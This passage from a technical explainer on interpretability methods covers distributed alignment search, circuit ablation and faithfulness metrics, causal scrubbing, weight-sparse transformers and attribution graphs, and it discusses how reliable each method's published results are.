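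If we instead rotate the activations back, replace the first coordinate and rotate forward again, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The graph was right, but we had looked for $x_1$ in the wrong coordinates.

Here we knew the angle. DAS finds a suitable rotation by gradient descent, the method that trains the networks themselves:

1. The researcher picks a node, a layer, and the number $k$ of rotated coordinates that will represent the node.
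2. The researcher collects pairs of base and source inputs and uses the graph to compute the correct output after each swap. These outputs serve as training labels.
3. Starting from an arbitrary rotation, the program rotates the activations from both runs, overwrites $k$ coordinates of the base run with those of the source run, rotates back and lets the network finish.
4. The program measures how far the network's output is from the label and adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the difference. The network's weights and the graph stay fixed.
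5. After many repetitions, the researcher freezes the rotation and computes IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

The swap in the third step has a compact formula. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the lists of activations from the base and source runs, the new activations are

$$h = h_b + R\,\big(R^{\top}h_s - R^{\top}h_b\big)$$

where the $k$ columns of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length one. Multiplying by $R^{\top}$ reads off the coordinates along these directions. The formula removes the base run's coordinates, adds the source run's, and leaves everything perpendicular to them as it was.

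### What DAS found in a trained network

The researchers who introduced DAS trained a network with three hidden layers on the same-different task until it made no mistakes, even with objects it had never seen. They then used DAS to search the network for the two middle nodes of the three-gate graph. When the first hidden layer had 16 neurons, DAS reached an IIA of 100 percent there with eight rotated coordinates per node and 88 percent with one.

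Without rotation, the best alignment using blocks of adjacent neurons scored 60 percent. Converting the learned rotation into the nearest assignment of whole neurons gave 73 percent. The researchers didn't try every possible set of neurons, so a neuron-by-neuron alignment might still exist, but none of those they tried came close. The graph that stores the first object scored about 50 percent even with DAS, as it did in the hand-built network.

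These are scores on the training pairs, and each is the best of three runs. Memorization is unlikely to explain the perfect score, though, because there were 640,000 training pairs and a rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 adjustable numbers.

A perfect score doesn't show what the coordinates contain. Coordinates that appear to hold the verdict "the first pair matches" might instead hold the two objects, with a later layer comparing them. To check for this, the researchers trained a second rotation within those coordinates to isolate the first object. It failed, scoring about 51 percent, so they concluded that the network does compute a verdict there.

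The same check gave a different result for BERT, an older language model, trained here to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. DAS found coordinates for the relation between the two words, such as "taxi" implying "car", with an IIA of 100 percent. But a second rotation of those coordinates isolated the identity of one of the words with an IIA of about 97 percent. The coordinates held the two words rather than the relation between them, so a graph with a node for the relation at that point would be misleading despite its perfect score.

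Scores between chance and 100 percent are harder to interpret, because they may reflect random errors or a graph that is right about some inputs and wrong about others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained the language model GPT-2 small to evaluate formulas of the form "($A$ and $B$) or $C$", where each letter stands for a simple comparison that is true half the time. When they searched for the final answer in the middle of the network, they found a location with an IIA of about 78 percent. They then tested which inputs could exchange values there without contradicting the graph. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "$A$ and $B$" was true. Swaps nearly always worked within a group but often failed between groups.

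We would expect this if the location held only $C$. Two inputs have the same value for "$A$ and $B$" in 10 of 16 cases, and in those cases swapping $C$ has the same effect as swapping the answer. In the other 6 cases, swapping $C$ gives the right output half the time. The expected score is 13/16, or 81 percent, close to the 78 percent that Li and colleagues found. The middling score therefore indicated that the graph was missing a node, and adding one for "$A$ and $B$" gave them a better account of the network.

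### How a language model counts months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) uses DAS to study how Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "What month is six months after August?" Earlier work had shown that such models represent the months in a circle, so the model might move six steps around the circle from August to February. It might instead start with 8, because August is the eighth month, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. Both algorithms give the same answers if carried out correctly.

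The researchers drew 4,096 pairs from prompts the model answered correctly, used 3,584 to train DAS and kept 512 for testing. They looked for the starting month, the number of months to add and the resulting month, using up to eight coordinates of the residual stream for each. For example, if the base prompt asks for two months after April and the source prompt for six months after October, replacing the base prompt's starting month with the source prompt's should produce December, two months after October.

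The search pointed to the MLP block in layer 18. Just before this block, IIA on the test pairs was 93.4 percent for the starting month and 97.5 percent for the number to add. Just after it, IIA for the starting month was about 80 points lower, while the resulting month could now be swapped with an IIA of 85.2 percent. The block evidently combines the two quantities. But either algorithm would combine them, so even these high scores couldn't be used to tell which one the network follows.

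To decide between the two algorithms, Feucht and colleagues swapped values between tasks. If the model computes 14 on the way to February, moving that result from the August question into a plain sum such as "3+5=" should make the model answer 14. The circle algorithm never produces a 14. In over 60 percent of these swaps, the model gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month. Results moved from questions whose answer is March gave 3 or 15, depending on the sum in the question. Moving the result of 6+8 into a question about months also made the model answer "February". Swaps in this direction succeeded about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without a swap.

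The model's mistakes are also evidence for addition. It was right every time when the count stayed within the year, but only 55 percent of the time when the count went past December. If the model were counting around a circle, passing December would be no harder than passing any other month.

A success rate of 60 percent is far from an exact match, so the addition graph doesn't account for everything the model does. But the result is strong evidence against the circle algorithm, under which there is no reason to expect those numbers. The case for weekdays is weaker because the swaps came out four too high, and Feucht and colleagues had to count Monday as 5 instead of 1 to make the predictions fit. They acknowledge that this is messy and that they don't understand how the model numbers the weekdays.

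### The risk in fitting the map

Fitting the alignment map to data lets researchers find nodes they would never find by guessing, and it makes a negative result less dependent on an arbitrary choice of neurons. But the training labels come from the graph being tested, and DAS searches for coordinates that make that graph appear correct, so a high score may partly reflect the search.

The researchers who introduced DAS tested how much the search can achieve by itself by applying it to untrained networks with random weights, which answered at chance. In small networks, IIA also stayed at chance. It rose only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large layer contains more accidental structure that the search can use. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports that more flexible, nonlinear maps can reach high scores on random networks far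 more easily.

Even a rotation can overfit in a large language model. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so choosing eight directions in it means fitting more than 32,000 numbers. Feucht and colleagues had 3,584 training pairs. A perfect score on those pairs would prove little, so they needed separate test pairs.

Test pairs provide stronger evidence the more they differ from the training pairs. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 70 of the 98 weekday prompts correctly, and all 4,096 weekday pairs came from those 70, so the test pairs were mostly new combinations of prompts already used in training. Feucht and colleagues also used the test scores to choose the number of coordinates, though with at most 16 options this probably raised the scores only slightly. The swaps between months and sums are much better evidence, because DAS was trained on each task separately and never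 on a swap between them. Even if a map performs well on new inputs, it may work through directions the network doesn't normally use.

DAS can also fail outright. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carry digit in two versions of a language model doing four-digit arithmetic. It used 1,024 pairs to train a variant of DAS that learns how many coordinates to swap. In every pair, a successful swap changes one digit of the answer, so neurons without any influence would score zero. On 64 held-out pairs, the swap succeeded once in one version (1.6 percent) and eight times in the other (12.5 percent).

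Such a failure may mean that the model has no separate variable for the carry, or that the search was too weak to find one. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) presents a newer method that scored higher than the published results for DAS, but DAS had been trained on less data and for less time. With the same data and training budget, the two methods performed equally well. A low score is therefore evidence against a graph only to the extent that the search had enough data and training to find the node if it was there.

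## How is a circuit tested against the rest of the network?

Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation. They remove everything outside the circuit to see whether the network can still do the task, and they remove the circuit to see whether the network then fails. Removing a component means replacing its activation with another value, and the choice of replacement can change the result.

### A circuit for choosing between two names

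Much of this work uses one circuit as its test case. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is the indirect object, "Mary". They measured the logit, the score the model gives each possible next token, of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

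A simple algorithm would do the job: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for everything later in the network. Path patching changes it only for a chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names.
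2. Run the original sentence again, but give the receiver (at first the model's output, later other heads) the head's value from the second sentence. The other heads still get the original value.
3. Measure how far the logit difference falls.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the final circuit contains 26 of them, in seven groups.

| Group | What its heads do |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Notice that a name has occurred before and record where |
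| Previous token heads | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Induction heads | Use that information to detect the repeated name by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
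| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the regular name movers are missing |

Path patching takes a separate run for each connection, which becomes slow in larger models. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge at once, using two runs of the model and one calculation of gradients:

$$\text{effect of } (u \to v) \;\approx\; \big(a_u^{\text{new}} - a_u^{\text{orig}}\big)\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial\,\mathrm{in}_v}$$

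The bracket is the difference in the sender's activation between the two inputs, and the last factor is the slope of the score $m$ with respect to the receiver's input. This is a linear estimate, so it can be wrong when the network responds nonlinearly. A common variant, EAP-IG, reduces the error by averaging the slope over several points between the two inputs. Researchers usually rank edges by these estimates, keep the top ones and test the resulting circuit with real ablations.

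### Backup heads

To check that they had found all the name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, though they had expected the model to fail. When they repeated path patching on the ablated model, they found that other heads were now copying the name, and they added eight of these to the circuit. Before the ablation, four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers, while the others had done different things, such as copying the subject of a clause. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model has these backup heads because of dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so trains it to work when parts are missing.

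A component can therefore produce most of a behavior in the intact network and still seem unnecessary when someone removes it. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and gives the right answer if either succeeds. Removing either circuit alone doesn't change the answer, even though the model uses both.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

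Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for such cases. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when everything outside circuit $C$ is ablated, and $F(M)$ is the same average for the full model $M$.

Faithfulness requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. The gap for the 26-head circuit was 0.46, and the circuit achieved 87 percent of the model's logit difference. This notion of faithfulness is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's because it measures how much of the behavior the circuit preserves, not whether the process has been described correctly.

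Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when both suffer the same damage. For every set $K$ of the circuit's components,

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

should be small. In the example with two identical circuits, suppose that a researcher has found only the first. Its faithfulness is perfect. But if $K$ is that whole circuit, nothing remains of $C$, while $M$ still performs the task with the second circuit, so the difference is large.

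Minimality requires every component $v$ to earn its place. For each $v$ there must be some set $K$ of other components for which

$$\big|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\big|$$

is large. Removing $K$ first gives backup parts a chance to show an effect.

The 26 heads passed the minimality test, although some changed the logit difference by only about 1 percent of its original value. Completeness was harder to establish because testing all 67 million subsets of the 26 heads is impractical. Wang and colleagues instead tried random subsets, whole groups, and subsets chosen by a greedy search for large differences. The random subsets and whole groups produced only small differences, but the search found subsets with a difference of up to 3.09, which is 87 percent of the full model's logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). Evidently, components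 outside the circuit could produce much of the same behavior.

A comparison with a smaller circuit shows why faithfulness alone is a poor guide. When Wang and colleagues left out the backup and negative heads, along with some others, the gap to the full model shrank from 0.46 to 0.1. The smaller circuit was more faithful, but even testing random subsets of its heads was enough to show that it was incomplete. All these scores were also measured with the MLP blocks intact, since Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads. When they removed every MLP block after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

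Later work usually puts the faithfulness score on a scale that starts from a fully ablated model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[m(C,x) - m(\emptyset,x)]}{\mathbb{E}\,[m(M,x) - m(\emptyset,x)]}$$

where $m$ is the measure of performance, $x$ is an input and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything ablated. The paper uses "completeness" for something simpler than Wang and colleagues did, namely the same score after ablating the circuit itself. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. These aren't limits, however. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports faithfulness scores of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another. The first circuit, on its own, had a much larger logit difference than the model it came from, which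 is no more a match than 0.07 is.

### What to put in a component's place

Suppose a head outputs 9 when the first name is repeated and 11 when the second is. Later layers might use the fact that the number is near 10 to predict that a name comes next, and whether it is above or below 10 to choose which name.

Zero ablation replaces the number with 0, which destroys both signals. It tests whether the network can do the task with nothing from this head. Mean ablation replaces the number with its average, 10, which keeps the first signal but removes the second. It tests whether the network needs the information that varies from sentence to sentence. Resampling ablation replaces the number with the head's value on another sentence, perhaps 9 where it should be 11. This also keeps the first signal, but it replaces the second with a possibly false one.

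Wang and colleagues used mean ablation rather than zero ablation because 0 is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the usual average. In their experience, zero ablation also gave noisy results. They averaged over sentences with three different names because one name always occurs twice in the original sentences, and an average over those would have preserved the information that a name was repeated.

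*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization where most of Wang's team also worked, argues for resampling. When researchers call a component unimportant, they usually mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task, not that the network would still work with any value there. Replacing an activation with one from a random input removes its connection to the current input but keeps its other usual properties. An average, however, may be a value that the component never produces, like the 10 in the example.

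Resampling can also hide what part of a circuit does when the replacement activations come from a closely matched input. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a model must remember whether a variable in a program is a set or a string. The inputs in each matched pair use the same variable name but differ in the variable's type. Swapping activations within a pair therefore leaves the name intact, so the part of the circuit that copies the name appears to do nothing.

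### How far the score depends on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices involved in testing a circuit by ablation, including whether to ablate whole components or single edges, and whether to do so at every token or only at those the circuit specifies. No two of the seven earlier studies they looked at had made all the same choices.

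Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect object circuit, whose score of 87 percent came from mean ablation of whole heads at specified tokens. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of edges, so ablating the edges outside it fits that description better. When Miller and colleagues did this, the median score rose well above 100 percent. Scores were lower when they resampled instead of averaging, and when they ablated at every token. They were also higher for sentences with the names in the order B, A, B, A than for A, B, B, A, where the final A is the right answer. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for a circuit discovered automatically on A, B, B, A sentences, which scored −0.12 on that order and 0.20 on B, A, B, A.

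The score also depends on whether one averages before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 3 and 3. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which here gives 3 for both and a score of 100 percent, even though the circuit matches the model on neither sentence. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 300 and 60, which average to 180. For the real circuit, Miller and colleagues found a few sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and even the middle half of the scores spread over as much as 50 points. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

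A second case shows how strongly the choice of replacement values can affect the score. The model Pythia 2.8B can recall which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the entire model, it got about 33 percent right, as expected from guessing. When they instead resampled from athletes who played a different sport, it got 0 percent, because the inserted values pushed it towards a wrong answer. The published circuit also scored 0 percent under resampling and did far better under mean ablation. This doesn't refute the original finding, which was only meant to locate where the model recalls the sport.

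Miller and colleagues argue that no single ablation method is the correct one, using a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program instead of trained. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling, which leaves it unchanged. Earlier researchers had judged automatic search methods that used resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, and the methods had seemed to fail. All three methods performed perfectly when judged against the resampling circuit, with edge ablations throughout.

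Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". For example, a circuit for indirect objects may or may not include the components that make the model output a name at all. Zero ablation includes these components in the task, while mean ablation treats their contribution as given. This conclusion seems right, and it makes a faithfulness score nearly meaningless unless the ablation method is reported with it. But a difference in task doesn't explain every discrepancy between scores. If a proposed circuit consists of edges and scores well only when whole heads are ablated, the evidence supports a larger circuit than the one proposed.

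### Causal scrubbing

None of these ablations tests the descriptions attached to the components. The 26-head circuit would still have scored 87 percent if the description of the name movers were wrong. Redwood Research designed causal scrubbing to test the descriptions and the circuit together.

Its introductory example is a network that receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks the same for the second, and D reports whether either check succeeded. The third number and a further component, C, supposedly don't matter. The test goes as follows:

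1. Choose a random reference input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each component in the hypothesis, choose at random an input for which the corresponding node of the graph has the same value. For A, (8, 0, 4) qualifies, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3.
3. Treat whatever feeds into that component in the same way, back to the inputs. For anything that supposedly doesn't matter, use its activation on a completely random input.
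4. Run the network with all these replacements in place, repeat for many reference inputs, and compare the average performance with that of the intact network.

If the hypothesis is right, the replacements should make no difference. A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements, so it has more ways to fail. Redwood Research ran this test on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Testing two partial accounts of how it does this preserved 88 and 84 percent of its performance, but testing them together preserved only 72 percent. A single run of the combined test used up to 51 different inputs.

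The second trial concerned induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern, such as by promoting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". In the simple textbook account, which many researchers had found convincing, the head looks for an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. This account preserved only 35 percent of the performance in a two-layer model. Redwood Research raised this to 86 percent by revising the account to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens and receive information by additional routes.

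Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions both insert activations from other inputs. An interchange intervention often changes a node's value, and it tests whether the network's output changes as the graph predicts. Causal scrubbing only makes swaps that leave every value in the graph unchanged, so the network's performance should stay the same. Erik Jenner and coauthors, who compared the two methods, point out that each accepts some explanations that the other rejects. Causal scrubbing is stricter because it treats every path through the network separately and can mix more inputs in one run, though this can make its running time grow exponentially with the size of the graph. It is also more lenient because it compares average performance, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

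A graph in which every node simply stores the whole input always passes causal scrubbing, since it permits no informative swap, though it explains nothing. Redwood Research lists subtler failures:

- If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't tell which of them a component detects.
- If a hypothesis leaves out components that hold back a rule of thumb, like the negative name movers, the rule may seem to account for more of the performance than it does.
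- Replacing two correlated activations independently can cancel out some harmful noise, which makes a wrong hypothesis look better.

The scores are also hard to interpret. One of the method's developers wrote a few months later that he no longer thought he knew what such percentages meant. A score of 95 percent would have persuaded him that an explanation was basically correct, but at lower scores he couldn't tell whether it was nearly right or too incomplete to be useful. The results contributed to Redwood Research's decision to stop working on interpretability.

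### Which published circuits pass

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the requirements for a circuit into statistical tests with a definite pass or fail:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. A circuit passes if its share of wins is between 40 and 60 percent.
- **Independence:** after the circuit is knocked out, the performance of what remains should reveal nothing about how well the full model does on the same example.
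- **Minimality:** each edge should matter more than most edges on random paths that the researchers add to the circuit for comparison.

They applied these tests to two circuits in compiled transformers and four that researchers had found in trained ones. The four were the circuits for induction and indirect objects, one for completing the documentation of a Python function (docstring), and one for continuing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year (greater-than).

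| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

Some failures are more serious than others. A circuit that did very slightly worse than the model on every example would fail equivalence completely, though few people would mind. The minimality failures matter more, because Shi and colleagues could delete about 20 percent of the edges in the indirect object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. The passes for equivalence and independence are weaker evidence than they look, because a circuit passes these tests if the data do not show a violation, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss one.

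Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones, which is a much easier test to pass. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent as many edges as the whole model, so they are far from arbitrary even though they fail the strict tests. Oddly, in knockout tests on the same two tasks, resampling the whole model did less damage than resampling the circuit alone. The effect disappeared with zero ablation, so they warn against judging a circuit by knockout damage alone.

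### Sufficiency and necessity in recent work

Recent studies often report both how well a circuit performs alone and how much performance the model loses without it. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) calls the second measure "kill". It equals 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as removing all the candidate components, and it stays low if other components compensate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures sufficiency, necessity and size, and compares each of 75 circuits to 100 random sets that have the same number of edges. Beating random sets is now the minimum one should expect of a circuit, and all 75 circuits did so in every comparison.

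The two measures can pick out very different sets of edges. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. Ablating just 20 highly ranked edges pushed faithfulness below 0.1 in GPT-2 and in three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, but the circuits that could perform the task alone were often large. The 20 edges are a bottleneck, but they may not be the mechanism, because removing a bottleneck can stop a computation that happens elsewhere.

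A high score also doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task. *GKnow* (2026) studies how models with 7 and 8 billion parameters handle gender, and looks for the smallest circuits that recover at least 80 percent of performance. Some have about 10,000 edges, less than 1 percent of the total. But the circuit found for predicting gender from stereotypes scored higher on predicting gender from pronouns than the circuit found for the pronoun task did.

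Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code so that their circuits would be easier to isolate. They forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models, so each neuron had only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that did the task to a fixed standard when every other node was set to its average over the training data. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. They were also necessary for the tasks, since ablating only the circuit's few nodes severely harmed performance.

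One of these circuits, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The nodes here are single neurons and channels instead of whole attention heads, so each can contain far less unexplained computation than a name mover can.

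A second circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a long list would dilute the signal, and the full model indeed failed to close long nested lists correctly. Dense models of similar ability also failed. Wang and colleagues had similarly predicted that, because GPT-2 small finds the right name by detecting that the other one is repeated, repeating the right name too would cause more errors. The error rate rose from 0.7 to 23 percent, but it was only 0.4 percent when they instead repeated the wrong name once more. Such successful predictions are good evidence because they concern the intact model rather than an ablated one, and inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

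Even these circuits don't meet causal scrubbing's standard. Gao and colleagues found that activations that supposedly had the same meaning were interchangeable only on some tasks. In early experiments, replacing irrelevant nodes with random values from the training data hurt performance much more than replacing them with averages. Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models.

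Researchers have begun to use sparse models to study dense ones by training the two together with maps that translate between their activations. In one task, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the sparse models' nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of the dense models it examined.

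## How closely do attribution graphs match the language model they describe?

Researchers can test a circuit by removing the network's own components, but the features in an attribution graph belong to a replacement model. The graph's accuracy therefore depends on whether that model reaches its outputs by the same steps as the original network.

### Building the graph

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder to imitate a language model's MLP blocks. An ordinary transcoder learns to predict one block's output from its input, using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers previously relied on sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a network's activations. Transcoders instead imitate what a block does to its input, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains, so researchers can trace one feature's influence on another through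 the block.

In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The feature activations $a^\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

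where $x^\ell$ is the residual stream. The weights $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ determine what the features read, and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ what they write. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between the predicted and real MLP outputs, plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On average, 88 and 235 of them were active per token.

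To explain the model's output on a particular prompt, researchers then do the following:

1. Substitute the transcoder for all the MLP blocks.
2. Freeze attention, so that every head gives each position the same weight as it did in the original model. They also freeze the factors that rescale the residual stream.
3. Add an error term at each layer and token position, equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. The result is the local replacement model, which is specific to this prompt.
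4. Compute the strength of every arrow between active features.
5. Prune the graph.
6. Group features that play similar roles and label them, using the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote.

The strength of the arrow from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t} \big(d_s^{\ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell\to t}\; e_t$$

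Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $d_s^\ell$ is what it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the pattern the target responds to. The matrix $J_{\ell\to t}$ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry information from layer $\ell$ to the target. Freezing makes this path linear, so the strengths of all the arrows into a feature add up exactly to the input that determines its activation.

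Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Three features respond to "digital" in different contexts and spellings. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features promote the same later features, so the researchers treat them as one node. They tried to automate this grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed.

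### Agreement by construction

The error terms make the local replacement model match the original exactly, however accurate or inaccurate the transcoder is. Suppose one number in an MLP block's output is 10 and the transcoder predicts 7. The error term is then 3, which brings the total to 10. If the transcoder had predicted 2, the error term would have been 8, and the total would still be 10. Even with a transcoder that always predicted zero, the local replacement model would reproduce the original's output exactly, because the error terms would supply everything the MLP blocks had computed.

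To test how well the transcoder works on its own, Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement model without error terms or frozen attention. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of prompts. The figure would probably be higher on ordinary text, because they excluded very easy predictions by using only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. The test is also demanding because a small error in an early layer gives later layers inputs unlike any in the transcoder's training data, and the errors can build up.

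Ameisen and colleagues also compare how the replacement model and the original respond to perturbations, and call the degree of agreement mechanistic faithfulness. A perturbation can expose a bad transcoder because the error terms stay fixed. If a change to the input raises the real MLP output from 10 to 14, the replacement model matches this only if the transcoder's prediction also rises by 4.

### Disturbing the original model

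In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed groups of features in the original model and checked whether later features and the output changed as the graph predicted. The results were mostly, but not entirely, consistent with the graphs. For the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

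Several choices made these tests easier to pass. The researchers usually tried a range of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal activations, since setting them to zero changed the output too little. They also froze attention. Under these conditions, an arrow that connects two features directly is "nearly forced to be confirmed", because the experiment measures almost the same linear effect that defines the arrow. The informative predictions are about indirect effects. If the graph has a chain from A through B to C, suppressing A will almost automatically weaken B, but it may or may not weaken C.

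In a more systematic test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in each graph and compared the effect on each later feature with the influence that the graph attributes to all paths between the two. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated, averaged 0.72. The graphs were therefore fairly good at identifying which effects would be large. But the correlation ignores the actual sizes of the effects, and the researchers removed the signs before computing it, so it doesn't measure whether the graphs correctly identified one feature as promoting or suppressing another. It also includes direct connections, which probably makes it higher than it would be for knock-on effects alone.

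In the strictest test, Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbation to the 18-layer model and its local replacement model, then compared how the whole internal state of each model changed. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. At 0.8, even the best rescaling leaves $1 - 0.8^2 = 36$ percent of the squared change unexplained, which is consistent with the reported squared error of about 40 percent.

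The two models diverged further with every layer. The predicted direction of changes became gradually less accurate, while their predicted size became so inaccurate that Ameisen and colleagues call the effect catastrophic. They suspect this happens because the replacement model's rescaling factors can't adjust. Larger transcoders reproduced the original activations better but were slightly worse at predicting the direction of changes and considerably worse at predicting their size, so more accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more faithful mechanism. On this evidence, a graph is a reasonable guide to an intervention's effects a few layers later but a poor guide to its effects many layers later.

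Several groups have since re-implemented the method on open models and reproduced many of the original findings, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools. The findings are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to Anthropic's models. But replications that share the method's simplifications can also share its errors, so tests on the original network are still necessary. For example, in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran all their interventions on a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks. Their experiments show that the features control this modified model's answers, but the original model might respond differently.

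Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, intervened on the original network, an image generator called FLUX.1[schnell]. FLUX refines noise into a picture in four steps, processing the written prompt and the image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. Mazur and colleagues trained a transcoder for each stream in 16 of the network's layers. Each of their graphs explains the activation of a single feature, such as one for cats' eyes, rather than the whole image.

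Researchers chose the 30 most influential features in each of 86 graphs, ablated them one at a time in the original network, and measured the effect on the other 29. They let attention change in response, unlike Ameisen and colleagues. The average Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.68 for graphs that explained image features and 0.55 for graphs that explained text features. Individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. Since the graphs came from the paper's case studies, these averages may not hold for graphs in general.

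The graphs of text features were worse at predicting effects than the graphs of image features, even though they accounted for more of the computation. Other features supplied 84 percent of what the text graphs were meant to explain, compared with 46 percent for the image graphs. The share of a computation that a graph assigns to readable nodes is therefore a poor substitute for testing the graph's predictions.

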